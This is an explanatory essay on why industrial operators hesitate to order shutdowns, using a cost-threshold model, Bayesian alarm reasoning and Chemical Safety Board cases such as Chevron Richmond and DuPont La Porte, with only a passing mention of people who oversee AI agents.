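# Why operators hesitate to shut systems down, and whether overseers of AI agents would too

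## What is a shutdown, and who may order one?

A shutdown is the deliberate stopping of a running industrial process. Refineries, chemical plants, drilling rigs, pipelines and power stations all have equipment for it, and somebody on shift usually has the authority to use it. Some of those people have kept the process running while warnings piled up. *Willingness to act* (2016), a briefing note from the Energy Institute, a British professional body, says that failure or hesitation to act contributed to well-known accidents, including the 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. People who watch AI agents now have a similar power to interrupt. These agents are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little human involvement. Whether either group hesitates, and why, depends on what a stop does, what is lost by stopping and whose decision it is.

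### Bringing a plant down

Engineers call a rapid stop of a machine or process a trip. A person can order one (a manual trip), or instruments can trigger one (an automatic trip). An emergency shutdown is a planned sequence that quickly brings a whole plant or unit to a safe state, often through several trips in a set order.

The order in which parts of a system are shut off matters because of what is inside the equipment. An escalator has a red button that anyone may press, and pressing it is usually safe. The legal scholar Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, contrasts this with a refinery or reactor, which holds material that is hot, under pressure or halfway through a reaction. The running process keeps the heat, pressure and reaction under control. If an operator cuts the power to everything at once, the cooling stops too, and the reaction may run out of control, burst a vessel or release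 toxic gas. It would be safer to stop the feed and the heating first and keep the cooling running. Standards for ordinary machinery also distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop before cutting the power.

Several layers of protection are meant to keep a disturbance from becoming a disaster. If the pressure in a vessel rises, for example, an alarm sounds at a first limit, and the control-room operator is supposed to find and correct the cause or stop the unit. If the pressure reaches a higher limit, an automatic trip closes the shutdown valves. If that also fails, a relief valve releases some of the contents before the vessel bursts, and physical containment is there to hold whatever escapes.

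So the operator is the first safeguard, and automatic systems are the backup. An operator who waits may be counting on the automatic trip to act if things get worse, and the Energy Institute lists that belief among the reasons people fail to act. The belief is reasonable up to a point, but an automatic trip responds only to what its sensors measure. Perez describes a 2004 explosion in Glasgow, where gas leaked from a corroded buried pipe into a factory basement that had no gas detector, so no alarm sounded beforehand.

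Anyone who can stop a machine can make two kinds of mistake. A false trip is a stop that turns out to have been unnecessary (engineers also say "spurious trip" when equipment causes it). A missed stop is a failure to stop in time when a stop was needed. Making one rarer tends to make the other more common. Washington's transit authority once did not advertise its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man trapped at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

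### What a stop costs

The plant loses output for as long as the unit is down. The Energy Institute also lists clean-up and possible action by regulators as consequences, and notes that operators worry about the extra work. Even a small stop takes time. When two operators on an offshore installation halted the start-up of a compressor to fix a leaking plug, the repair took twelve hours out of the schedule.

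The crew then has to restart the unit, which is itself dangerous. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board warned plants about this after Hurricane Harvey (CSB, 2017). Operators must re-establish stable flows, levels, temperatures and pressures at about the same time, while running many normally automatic systems by hand. *Process Safety Beacon* (2005), a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), lists further hazards, including imprecise instructions, valves left in the wrong position, tired crews and pressure to get the plant running again. Some continuous plants start up so seldom that hardly anyone on site has practice at it. The US Environmental Protection Agency also issued an enforcement alert about startups, *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (EPA, 2021).

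It is harder to say how much more dangerous startup is than normal running. A digest from the CSB repeats an industry estimate that accidents happen five times more often during startup, but that estimate goes back to a 1992 list of large property losses. The same digest cites a 2010 study of refineries in which half of the incidents happened during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent operations. AIChE counted more narrowly and found that three of 38 major incidents the CSB had investigated since 1998 occurred while continuous equipment was starting up. Those three killed 22 people and injured more than 170. These counts are hard to compare because they use different definitions. Still, startup takes up so little of a plant's life that even three in 38 is probably disproportionate.

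A plant can also be dangerous after it has been shut down. In 2002 a distillation column in Pascagoula, Mississippi, exploded five weeks after its operators had shut it down, according to the CSB digest. They had left 1,200 gallons of a reactive chemical inside, and steam leaking through closed valves slowly heated the chemical until it decomposed.

An operator who hesitates over a doubtful alarm may be worried about safety as well as money, because a needless shutdown exposes the crew to the dangers of a restart. "If in doubt, shut down" is still good advice when the possible accident is large.

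### Three kinds of power to stop

Shutdown authority is the recognised power to order a unit or system stopped without asking anyone else. Stop-work authority is a company policy that lets any worker halt a task they think is unsafe, such as a colleague opening a pipe. The right to refuse dangerous work is set by law and covers only the refusing worker's own labour. Companies and commentators sometimes treat these as the same thing, which makes it look as if anyone on a site could have stopped the plant.

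The main US regulation on emergency shutdown is *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119). It covers processes that hold listed chemicals above set quantities, or large amounts of flammable gas or liquid, but not the drilling of oil and gas wells. Employers must write operating procedures for every phase from first startup onwards. These must state when an emergency shutdown is required and assign "shutdown responsibility to qualified operators", so that it is done safely and in good time. Employers must also train operators in the procedures, with a refresher at least every three years, and maintain the shutdown equipment.

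Only qualified operators may be assigned the task because the steps of a shutdown must be done in order, and a person who does not know that order can do harm. But the clause covers responsibility, not authority. It does not explicitly allow the operator to act without first telephoning a manager, and it lets the employer set the conditions for a shutdown. Two plants can therefore both comply while giving the person at the control board quite different amounts of freedom to act.

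Workers who are not qualified operators have much less. The leading case on their rights is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). At an appliance factory in Marion, Ohio, maintenance men had to clear fallen parts from a wire-mesh screen about twenty feet above the floor. Several had fallen partly through it, and in June 1974 one fell to his death. Two of his colleagues, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, complained to the maintenance superintendent and then asked the plant's safety director how to reach the federal safety agency, OSHA. The director gave them the details and told them they "had better stop and think" about what they were doing. The next night their foreman ordered them onto the old screen, apparently against the company's own standing instructions. They refused, and the company sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours of the shift and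 put written reprimands in their files.

The Court unanimously upheld the federal regulation that protected them, but its conditions are narrow. The worker must act in good faith and have no reasonable alternative. A reasonable person in the same position would have to conclude that there is a real danger of death or serious injury, and too little time to go through inspectors and courts as usual. Where possible, the worker must also have asked the employer to correct the danger and been refused. OSHA's *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work* still lists much the same conditions, and says only that employees "may" have the right to refuse.

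The limits the Court described in the regulation matter more for shutdowns. Workers who invoke it cannot order the employer to fix the hazard, and they cannot clear other people out of the danger. If a court later finds that they acted unreasonably or in bad faith, they can lose their jobs. Congress had been wary of giving even officials the power to stop work. It rejected proposals to let the Labor Department close a plant on its own order, so the department has to ask a federal judge.

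Perez points out that, as a result, the employee best placed to notice a leak often has only the right to walk away from it, while somebody in a control room, who may not have seen the leak, has the power to stop the unit. California has since narrowed this gap for refineries.

### Why a needed stop does not happen

There are at least four possible reasons why nobody shut a plant down before an accident, and each calls for a different remedy. The fact that the plant kept running does not by itself show that somebody lacked the nerve to stop it.

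| Reason | The person's position | What would have brought the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Danger not recognised | Sees no warning, or takes the warning for something harmless | A correct diagnosis |
| Signal doubted | Suspects danger but is not sure the alarm or reading is right | Better evidence |
| No authority or means | Wants a stop but may not order it, or cannot carry it out | Permission, or a working control within reach |
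| Unwillingness | Sees a case for stopping and could order it, but holds back because of what ordering it would cost | A lower cost |

Strictly, reluctance means only unwillingness, but the Energy Institute uses its title phrase more loosely. Its fourteen "factors affecting willingness to act" include fear of reprimand and commercial pressure, but also lack of training and uncertainty about whether a vapour is steam or smoke. That is reasonable for a manager's checklist, but it mixes unwillingness with other reasons for not stopping, which makes it harder to tell whether people are deterred from stopping by what they would lose by it.

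In practice, doubt and unwillingness are hard to distinguish. The note records a joke from offshore platforms, where crews call the emergency shutdown button the "P45 button", after the form a British employee receives on leaving a job. Someone who half believes the joke has a motive to decide that the vapour is steam. He may also demand more certainty before he acts than he would if a false trip had no consequences for him. The probability of danger at which he would act is his stopping threshold. If an investigator asks him afterwards, he will probably mention the uncertainty and not the motive, and he may be sincere.

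Failure to recognise the danger can be easier to establish. At DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, on 15 November 2014, about 24,000 pounds of methyl mercaptan, a toxic and flammable chemical, escaped inside an insecticide building and killed four workers. The CSB's *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019) begins its account with a shutdown of the unit five days earlier. Water had got into a feed pipe and formed an ice-like plug that blocked the restart. Staff warmed the pipe with hot water and opened valves to a vent line to give the expanding chemical an outlet. In the early hours of the 15th the plug cleared, and liquid methyl mercaptan ran into the vent line, which was not meant to carry it.

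At 2:51 am high-pressure alarms sounded in the control room. Condensate, mostly water, had been collecting in the vent line for years, and the operators had often brought the pressure down by draining it by hand. The shift supervisor and another operator went to the building separately, probably to drain it again. Somebody, most likely the supervisor, opened the drain valves, and the chemical poured out. Gas detectors in the building set off more alarms from 3:24 am. Gas alarms had already gone off 32 times in the previous 17 hours, and staff had attributed them to the work on the blocked pipe. At about 3:30 the second operator radioed for help, and colleagues ran in without breathing equipment. One of them died, and so did his brother, who went in to try to rescue him, carrying short-duration escape respirators.

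Control room staff took about 40 minutes to realize that there was a major release. Staff turned off the pump feeding the leak at 6:02 am but did not close the valve that isolated the storage tank until 10:07. They had the means to stop the release throughout. The CSB gives four reasons for the slow recognition: the board operator was focused on the pressure, the staff had come to regard releases and gas alarms as normal, nobody wore a personal detector, and the building had no alarm of its own. People can smell methyl mercaptan at one five-thousandth of the legal exposure limit, so the workers had smelled it every day without coming to harm. One of them told the investigators, "I didn't think MeSH was that dangerous," using the plant's name for the chemical.

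None of the four reasons concerns what the staff or the company stood to lose by stopping. The board did criticise DuPont's bonus scheme, but because it may have discouraged workers from reporting injuries and near misses, not from stopping a pump. The staff acted within minutes of the first pressure alarm, but they had the wrong diagnosis, and a promise that nobody would be blamed for a false trip would not have corrected it.

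## Why would someone with authority to stop hold back?

The staff at La Porte did not know what they were dealing with, but other operators suspect danger, have the authority to stop, and keep the plant running anyway. The usual explanation is that an unnecessary shutdown, or a failure to shut down when needed, has different consequences for the operator than for the company. Simple arithmetic makes that explanation precise enough to check.

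### The stopping threshold

*Goal Conflicts*, a chapter of the textbook *Behind Human Error*, describes people at work making trade-offs "between the risks of different errors" while uncertain and short of time. For an operator facing a doubtful alarm, the two errors are a false trip and a missed stop. Let F be the loss from a false trip, M the loss from a missed stop, and p the probability that the danger is real. Suppose also that nobody blames the operator for a justified stop.

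An operator who stops loses F if there was no danger, so the expected cost of stopping is (1 − p)F. An operator who keeps running loses M if there was, so the expected cost of running on is pM. Stopping is cheaper when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the stopping threshold. It depends only on the ratio between the two costs, so we can compare the threshold of a company that measures them in dollars with that of an operator who measures them in reprimands.

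In an example with invented figures, a false trip costs the company $2 million and a missed stop costs it $500 million. The company's threshold for stopping the plant is 2/502, or about 0.4%, so it should want the plant stopped at a one-in-250 chance of real danger. The hazards of restarting hardly change this. If each restart carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of another $500 million accident, a false trip would cost $500,000 more on average, and the threshold would rise to about 0.5%.

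A false trip brings the operator 1 unit of blame, and a missed stop brings 20. But the operator is blamed for a missed stop only a quarter of the time, because the accident may happen on the next shift, or investigators may blame the equipment or the managers. The expected blame for a missed stop is then 5 units, so the threshold for stopping is 1/6, or about 17%.

Suppose a leak is growing and the apparent probability of danger doubles every five minutes. Rising from 0.4% to 17% takes about 5.4 doublings, so the operator stops about 27 minutes later than the company should want. The operator has read the evidence correctly and is not careless.

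The 27-minute delay depends heavily on the figures used. The one-quarter chance that the operator is blamed may be too low, since investigators often do blame the people at the controls. *Operating at the Sharp End* (Cook and Woods, 1994) cites surveys that attributed between 70% and 82% of incidents in anaesthesia to human error, and more than 70% of those in aviation to the crew. These are shares of incidents, not the chance that a particular person is blamed. Still, raising that chance to three quarters would lower the operator's threshold to about 6% and shorten the delay to 20 minutes.

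The example also leaves out the operator's own safety. If a missed stop also has a one-in-ten chance of injuring or killing the operator, and that harm counts as 1,000 units, the threshold drops below 1% and the delay falls to about six minutes. If the explanation is right, people who work far from the hazard should hesitate more than people beside it, other things being equal.

The formula is better read as describing which way rewards and reprimands push operators' habits than as a calculation they make at the control board. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen doubted that operators make separate decisions at all. According to his *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), people doing familiar work use practice and know-how to choose among actions they already know, and distinct decisions were hard to isolate in his field studies.

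### What changes the costs

The Energy Institute's fourteen factors are easier to use once they are sorted by the part of the calculation that each would change.

| Effect on the calculation | Factors in the Energy Institute's list |
|---|---|
| Raises the personal cost of a false trip (F) | Fear of reprimand or of colleagues' derision; past experience of someone being punished or ridiculed; commercial pressure; mixed messages from managers; a culture that discourages speaking up; extra work; having to challenge a senior person |
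| Lowers the apparent probability of danger (p) | Uncertainty about what the signal means; copying others who ignore it; disbelief or rationalisation; lack of training |
| Lowers the expected cost of a missed stop (M) | Complacency, in the sense of believing that automatic systems or someone else will deal with it |
| Moves the whole threshold | Managers' tolerance of risk; the operator's personality |

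Half of the list concerns the consequences of a false trip, and most of those entries are about how other people will react. Their reaction can be unofficial. The Energy Institute describes managers who say they support shutdowns but whose body language shows they would prefer none. The offshore joke about the "P45 button" also reflects a concern about how others will react. If operators were certain to lose the job after a false trip, but lost it after only a quarter of accidents, the threshold for shutting down would be an 80% chance of an accident.

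The list does not show how often each factor matters, and an example in the same note suggests that some people with shutdown authority have a low threshold for using it. A shift manager at a batch plant twice shut down the whole plant when equipment failed in one area. He could have kept up production by using the storage between units, but his operators would then have been running the plant in an unusual state while trying to fix the failure. The note presents this as a manager using his judgement, which he saw as his job.

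### Why most alarms are false

When real danger is rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a dangerous gas leak develops in one shift out of a thousand. A gas detector sounds in 95% of shifts with a leak. It also sounds in 5% of shifts without one, because of steam, solvent fumes or a faulty sensor.

Over 100,000 shifts, the detector will sound in 95 of the 100 shifts with a leak and in 4,995 of the 99,900 without one. So when it sounds, the chance that there is a leak is 95 in 5,090, or about 1.9%. This calculation applies Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in.

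That 1.9% is well above the company's threshold of 0.4% and well below the operator's 17%. If the only choices are to stop or to carry on, the company should want a stop at every alarm, while the operator would carry on every time. The company's policy means about 53 needless stops for every real leak. At $2 million each, they cost about $105 million, which is much less than the $500 million accident.

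With three shifts a day, however, this plant would stop needlessly about once a week. Its customers would go elsewhere, and each further stop would cost more than $2 million. Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods (2022) write in *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience* that an organisation would struggle to compete if it gave up schedule and efficiency at every uncertain warning, but would take far more risk than it realised if it always explained the warnings away.

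A second detector helps if it is independent of the first. The probability of a real leak then rises to about 27% when both sound, and even the reluctant operator stops. If both are responding to the same cloud of steam, the second alarm barely changes the probability. People on site learn these rates from experience, and their estimates may be roughly correct. Anyone at La Porte who judged by the gas alarms before the fatal release would have expected the next one to be harmless too.

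### Nobody sees the accident that did not happen

The formula assumes that nobody blames the operator for a justified stop. That requires people to tell a justified stop from a false trip, and often they cannot. In both cases the unit is down, output is lost and there has been no accident. Sometimes an inspection finds a cracked pipe, which shows that the stop was justified. But if pressure was rising and the cause disappeared when the process stopped, there may be nothing to find.

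Let J be the cost to the operator of a stop that was in fact justified. The threshold becomes:

p > F / (F + M − J)

If colleagues and managers treat every stop as a false trip, J equals F, and the operator's threshold rises from 17% to 20%. (The company also pays its $2 million for a justified stop, but M is so large that its threshold stays at 0.4%.) This increase is small, but it becomes large when the operator expects little blame for a missed stop. If that blame is only 1 unit, the same as for a false trip, the threshold rises from 50% with J at zero to 100% with J equal to F. The operator then gains nothing by stopping, however clear the danger.

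Keeping a system running usually draws no comment. Cook and Woods point out that people seldom judge an action to be an error unless it ended badly or nearly did, and that they then judge it knowing the outcome. An operator who kept the system running through a real danger and avoided an accident is therefore unlikely to be criticized.

Two cases from finance show that critics can fault a company both for failing to halt trading and for halting it. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital ruined itself in less than an hour, and critics said it should have halted trading as soon as staff knew something was wrong. In July 2015 the New York Stock Exchange found a fault in its systems and halted trading for more than three hours. The *New York Times* ran an opinion piece headed "The Bumbling and Irrelevant New York Stock Exchange". According to the software engineer Allspaw (2019), who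 compared the two cases, the piece in effect called the halt unnecessary for an ordinary glitch.

Allspaw has a stake in this dispute, because he, Woods, Cook and a fourth signatory had sent the newspaper a letter calling the halt a success. The newspaper did not print it. Part of the exchange's system had stopped working, but nobody can say what harm continued trading would have done, so neither side could prove its case. The letter also noted that the exchange's president announced the halt on television, took responsibility for it and praised the technical staff. The ridicule therefore fell more on the company and its president than on the people who found the fault.

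### Calm colleagues and a plan already under way

An operator who sees three calm colleagues in the control room will probably feel less worried, and with some reason. Their calm is evidence of safety if each has checked the readings independently, but the operator cannot tell from across the room whether they have. To continue the invented example, suppose a colleague is half as likely to be calm when the danger is real as when it is not. Three colleagues who checked independently would then lower the probability of danger from 27% after two alarms to about 4%. But if two of them are calm only because the third is, the calm of all three should count once, and the probability is still about 15%.

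Rank makes this worse, because a junior person who disagrees has to contradict someone who presumably knows more. The Energy Institute quotes the sociologist Charles Perrow on ships' officers who stay "aghast and silent" while the captain runs the ship aground. Perrow also described a co-pilot in Japan who tried in 1982 to pull the controls away from a captain who was not functioning properly, but Perrow considered this unusual. He wrote that pilots and co-pilots generally agree even when both are wrong.

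People also become attached to the explanation they started with. David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, writes in *How to design a safety organization* (2012) that the first signs of trouble in hazardous operations are always ambiguous, and that people who have settled on one view of a situation tend to miss or misread what contradicts it. He gives the example of skilled weather forecasters, who arrive at work looking for the unsettled part of the day's weather and follow up small discrepancies, most of which turn out not to matter. Less skilled forecasters react to whatever else is going on and don't set aside time for these checks.

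A crew that put the first alarm down to steam therefore has an explanation ready for the second. Waiting may also hurt the operator personally. Someone who stops the unit at the third alarm will have to explain why they did not stop it at the first, even if the danger turns out to be real. This raises J in the formula. If a late but justified stop brings the operator 2 units of blame, the threshold rises to 25%, so the delay after the first alarm makes a stop at the third less likely.

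### Sacrifice and drift

We can treat the possible losses as fixed when one operator faces one alarm. Production pressure is the explicit or implied incentives to keep output going, and over months and years it can change both those losses and what people regard as normal.

Woods distinguishes acute goals, such as this week's output, from chronic goals, such as safety. When pressure on the acute goals grows, people who are working hard to cope "sacrifice" tasks that serve the chronic ones, such as inspections or cross-checks. Safety margins shrink, which is hard to notice because each group in the organisation holds only part of the evidence. His main case is NASA before the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Investigators found that the agency had failed to balance safety against intense production pressure. After an accident, he says, safety staff are bolder about raising problems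 that hold up production, but as the memory fades, production pressure again outweighs safety. This happened at NASA before both the *Challenger* and the *Columbia* accidents.

The word "sacrifice" is also used in the opposite sense in this field. Allspaw calls the stock exchange's halt a "sacrifice decision" because the exchange gave up trading to protect something it valued more. An emergency shutdown is the same kind of sacrifice. It is hardest to make when people are already sacrificing safety for production. As Woods puts it, "safety investments are most important when least affordable".

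Rasmussen gives a more mechanical account, in which work moves within a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of safe operation. Managers cut costs to move away from economic failure, and workers find easier ways to do the job to move away from unacceptable workload. Both movements bring the work closer to the limit of safe operation.

People are slow to notice this because a hazardous plant has several layers of protection, and in such a system, Rasmussen writes, a breach of one defence has "no immediate, visible effect". A crew that runs with one gas detector out of service sees nothing happen, because the other layers hold. A maintenance team elsewhere may be postponing work on a valve because it assumes that the detectors will give warning. Each group's distance from the limit depends on what the other has done, and neither can see the whole system. Rasmussen's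 example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. He traces the accident to choices about ship design, cargo, passenger numbers, harbour berths and timetables. Different people had made these choices at different times, each trying to work economically.

Rasmussen based this account partly on court reports from Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl. All four were disasters, so they cannot show how many organisations come under the same pressure and do not drift. Huber and colleagues (2009), in *Learning from organizational incidents*, instead studied a chemical site with an almost incident-free recent history. Seven researchers spent four days there on field studies and interviews, and found that people often "borrowed from" safety to meet acute production goals, though this was a short visit to a single site. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned his account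 into a computer simulation, which reproduced the drift he described. This makes it more credible that his assumptions lead to his conclusion, but it cannot establish that real plants behave this way.

Drift also differs from reluctance, although the same pressure may cause both. An operator who has come to consider a weeping flange normal no longer sees a reason to stop. A "no blame" rule might have helped a few years earlier, when somebody still thought the flange was worth a shutdown but decided not to ask for one.

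### When it makes sense to wait

Delay can be reasonable, although the discussion above treats it as a fault. Operators often wait for more information, such as a second reading or a colleague's report from the field. If it will arrive soon and the danger develops slowly, stopping at once wastes money and needlessly exposes the crew to the risks of a restart. The Energy Institute accepts that delay and consultation may be right in some cases.

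The operator may also have options between carrying on and shutting down. *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations* describes an organisational response to incidents that begins with closer monitoring or a warning and escalates to a temporary halt as information comes in. On this view, an operator who has not yet shut the system down may be doing the job properly.

The argument is sound, and the earlier calculation can be extended to include it. Suppose a check will show for certain whether the danger is real, and let h be the chance that a real danger turns into an accident before the check is finished. Stopping now costs (1 − p)F on average, as before. Waiting for the result costs phM, because the operator will stop in time unless the accident comes first. Waiting is the better choice when:

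h < (1 − p)F / (pM)

After a single alarm in the invented example, p is 1.9%, and the right-hand side comes to about 21% for the company. So if a real leak had less than a 21% chance of becoming an accident during the check, the company should want the operator to check first. The earlier conclusion that it should want a stop at every alarm held only because the operator could not find out more.

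After two alarms p is 27%, and the company should accept the wait only if h is below about 1%. The operator, who loses 1 unit from a false trip and 5 from a missed stop, would accept it if h is below about 55%. Allowing for the value of information can therefore give both a reason to wait, but it does not remove the gap between them.

The case for waiting fails when harm can occur before the operator gets the information they are waiting for. Rasmussen's account depends on whether crossing the boundary is reversible. If it is not, finding out a minute too late does not help the operator. The case also fails when no new information is coming. An operator who watches the same ambiguous gauge for twenty minutes is learning little, and under the formula, waiting has no value unless it provides information.

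Checking may itself be dangerous. The two men who went to the building at La Porte probably thought they were going to deal with a routine pressure problem, and at Chevron's Richmond refinery the fire broke out after staff stripped insulation from a leaking pipe. When a check sends people towards the hazard, the decision to check has to take into account what could happen to them there.

The risk of waiting also adds up. Suppose each five-minute delay carries a 1% chance that a real danger becomes an accident. Each delay is easy to defend on its own, but twelve in a row carry about an 11% chance of an accident within the hour. An operator who decides afresh every five minutes, with no deadline for the answer, may never reach a point where waiting another five minutes looks unreasonable.

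## What happened in refineries and chemical plants?

On 6 August 2012, staff at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, kept a leaking unit running for about two and a half hours while they tried to learn more about the leak. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015) gives the fullest account. The Board's investigators took statements from all 19 employees whom the vapour cloud later engulfed, and some of them explained why they had not stopped the work.

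### The leak at Richmond

At about 3:50 pm an operator doing routine checks found an 18-inch puddle under the crude unit, which separates crude oil into streams by boiling point. Oil was dripping from an insulated pipe 14 feet overhead. The pipe carried light gas oil at close to 640°F, which Chevron's data sheet gives as the temperature at which the oil catches fire in air without a spark. Nobody could isolate the pipe from the distillation column, so stopping the flow meant shutting down the unit.

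The operator's supervisor and the shift team leader saw about 40 drips a minute. They thought the leak was serious but too small to require a shutdown. They called the refinery's fire department, which taped off an area 20 feet square. About 40 people eventually came to the unit, including a refinery business manager, 14 operations staff, two inspectors and 15 firefighters. At about 5 pm the shift team leader had the control room reduce the feed by 5,000 barrels a day.

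The inspectors told the group that sulphur compounds in the oil were thinning the pipe, but that recent measurements showed the wall was thick enough to last until 2016. The group therefore suspected a local cause, such as a support rubbing against the pipe. Chevron had measured the wall at 19 places, none of them on the 52-inch section that was leaking. The steel in that section contained very little silicon and corroded much faster than the elbow next to it, which Chevron had measured. In 2002, an inspector had found that the section had lost about a third of its wall thickness. Nobody entered the reading in the part of the database that tracked corrosion or measured that section again.

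Workers can sometimes clamp a small hole while a unit is running. The group decided to strip off the insulation to see whether to use a clamp or shut the unit down. Firefighters first pulled at the insulation from the ground with a pike pole, a long pole with a hooked metal end, and stopped when the pipe moved. The pole may have pierced the pipe, since its tip matches an apparent puncture in the failed section.

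Contractors then built a scaffold, and two firefighters climbed it and began to cut away the metal sheathing. White vapour came out, but they kept cutting until oil-soaked insulation caught fire a few feet from them. Hose crews put the fire out, and the two firefighters climbed down. Operations staff had the crews knock off more insulation with jets of water. By then oil was spraying from the pipe. Several operations managers decided to shut the unit down, which takes hours.

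The leak suddenly grew much worse, and a hot, opaque cloud engulfed 19 employees, including people standing well outside the taped area. The cloud ignited about two minutes later, at around 6:30 pm, just after 18 of them had got out. The nineteenth, a firefighter in an engine 65 feet from the leak, escaped through the flames in his protective clothing. Six employees had minor injuries. Officials told people in the surrounding towns to stay indoors until after 11 pm, and over the next few weeks about 15,000 people sought treatment for complaints such as breathing problems and sore throats. Hospitals admitted about 20 of them.

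### Who wanted to stop, and who decided

Some of the people at the leak recommended a shutdown. One employee told investigators that the unit should have been shut down once it was clear that nobody could isolate the pipe. But after giving that opinion, the employee said, "I walked away because I let the head operator handle the decisions."

Another employee suspected that the oil was coming from higher up the pipe than the group believed, and asked whether they should stop and think again. Operations management replied, "This is an emergency. We need it done right now." Everybody else seemed to agree, and the employee stopped arguing: "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself."

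The second employee's statement is direct evidence of unwillingness. This person saw a reason to stop, believed that stopping was possible, and held back because of how others would react. The first employee may have thought the decision was someone else's. Chevron's stop-work policy gave "any individual" the authority to stop unsafe work. It is doubtful that this authority could have shut down the crude unit, although the U.S. Chemical Safety Board treats it that way. An employee who invoked the policy could presumably have stopped workers from stripping the insulation, but the unit would have kept running until the head operator or a manager ordered a shutdown.

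Most of the evidence suggests that the people who did decide failed to recognise the danger. None of them knew that the pipe had worn so thin. Some firefighters thought the oil was at about 130°F and mistook the white vapour for smoke. A hazard sheet prepared before the work listed the pressure in the pipe but not the temperature. The refinery also had no written guidance on when a leak required a shutdown. The investigators think the group would probably have shut the unit down if it had known the pipe's condition.

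With that knowledge, the group would also have seen that stripping the insulation was pointless, because the unit would have had to be shut down whatever the firefighters found. The pipe was probably too weak to hold an ordinary clamp, and designing one to enclose the whole thinned section could have taken days.

Misdiagnosis is a weaker explanation for what the operations staff did after the insulation caught fire. They presumably knew that oil leaves the column hot, and they had just watched it ignite, but they continued with the same plan, using hoses. They may have become attached to the plan or wanted to save the unit's output. In their account of the response, the investigators don't mention any manager who talked about lost production or feared blame for a shutdown.

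In April 2010, operators at the same refinery reported a leak from a hot jet-fuel pipe and told management they had serious concerns about keeping the unit running. It ran for two more days, until the leak became much worse. The CSB concluded from the two incidents that decision-making at Richmond encouraged continued operation despite hazardous leaks. The 2010 case is the clearer example of a choice to keep running, because the operators had objected and there was plenty of time to act. But the operators' problem was apparently that they lacked the power to stop the unit, and there is no record of why others overruled or ignored them.

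### What employees expected to happen if they stopped a job

Chevron had some warning that its employees hesitated to stop unsafe work. In a 2008 survey of 389 operators and mechanics, 68% said they would stop unsafe work by anyone at any time, while 95% said that was how things ought to be. Another 7% said they would rarely or never do it. The survey firm also asked how people at the refinery felt about stopping unsafe work. The share of operators and mechanics who answered that it "could get you in trouble" rose from 7% in 2008 to 12% in 2010. In both years, about a quarter answered that it was probably best to go to a supervisor first.

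Managers and engineers also seemed to become less willing. The share who would stop anyone at any time fell from 77% to 64%, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board calls statistically significant. However, only 47 managers and engineers answered in 2008, and if nothing had changed, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in nine. The rise among operators and mechanics is more convincing, since chance would produce it only about one time in sixty.

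These answers are about unsafe work in general, and people may feel differently about shutting down a crude unit. The investigators found that employees at Richmond had successfully used stop-work authority when a colleague skipped a step in a procedure, wore the wrong protective equipment or worked in dangerous weather. They had more difficulty using it for leaks, vibration and other process problems, especially when considering a shutdown. Stopping a colleague from climbing without a harness delays one job for a few minutes, and everybody can see what was wrong. But someone who stops a crude unit over a slow drip may have to persuade a group of more senior people that they have misjudged the leak.

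The investigators therefore think stop-work authority is a poor safeguard against major accidents. People have to use it in the middle of an emergency, after other defences have failed, and they may have to contradict the group. The CSB prefers shutdown criteria written in advance, so staff only have to check whether a leak meets them. Chevron adopted such criteria after the fire, and a similar leak would now require a shutdown. California also changed its rules for refineries.

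The CSB had made much the same argument about a 1999 fire that killed four people at the Tosco Avon refinery in Martinez, also in California. Tosco's managers said that workers had the authority to stop the pipe replacement that led to the fire, and should have used it. The investigators answered that a worker might have had to defy a supervisor's direct instructions, and that idle contractors and equipment cost money, which adds to the pressure to finish. This explanation is plausible, but it is the investigators' general reasoning about stop-work policies. After an accident, managers can also use such a policy to blame workers, as Tosco's did, by saying that anybody could have stopped the job.

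The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2017) again lists employees' reluctance to use stop-work authority among the contributing causes of the Richmond fire. The interviews and surveys support the claim that some employees were reluctant, but it is harder to show that their reluctance caused the fire. At least two people had spoken up without changing the plan, and the managers might have overruled a formal objection too.

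### An operator who did not need permission

It is much clearer who had authority in a case at an unnamed plant, published in a 2018 book on safety culture by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of AIChE. H2Tools, a hydrogen safety website, reproduces the case. The plant's written procedures let operators on duty start an emergency shutdown without anyone else's approval. The training materials included the same rule, and operators confirmed in interviews that they had received the training and understood the procedures.

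The temperature and pressure rose rapidly during a runaway reaction, and the control room operator did not shut the process down. Flammable material escaped and exploded as a vapour cloud, injuring people and causing significant damage.

The operator told investigators that he had not felt comfortable ordering the stop, and that a supervisor should have been there to make the decision. He explained that people investigating earlier stops had often second-guessed them. The plant's own incident reports supported his account. They described other actions that operators could have taken to bring the process under control while keeping it running. Some suggested disciplinary action, although the company never took any.

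Among these cases, this is the strongest evidence that an operator was unwilling to stop, and the blame is documented. The operator mentioned it himself. He had a motive to shift responsibility to the investigators, but he could not have invented the reports he complained about, which existed before the explosion. Nobody had punished an operator for a stop, so it was the prospect of criticism that deterred him. If he expected investigators to look for a way he could have kept the plant running, even a justified stop would have exposed him to criticism (J in the earlier formula).

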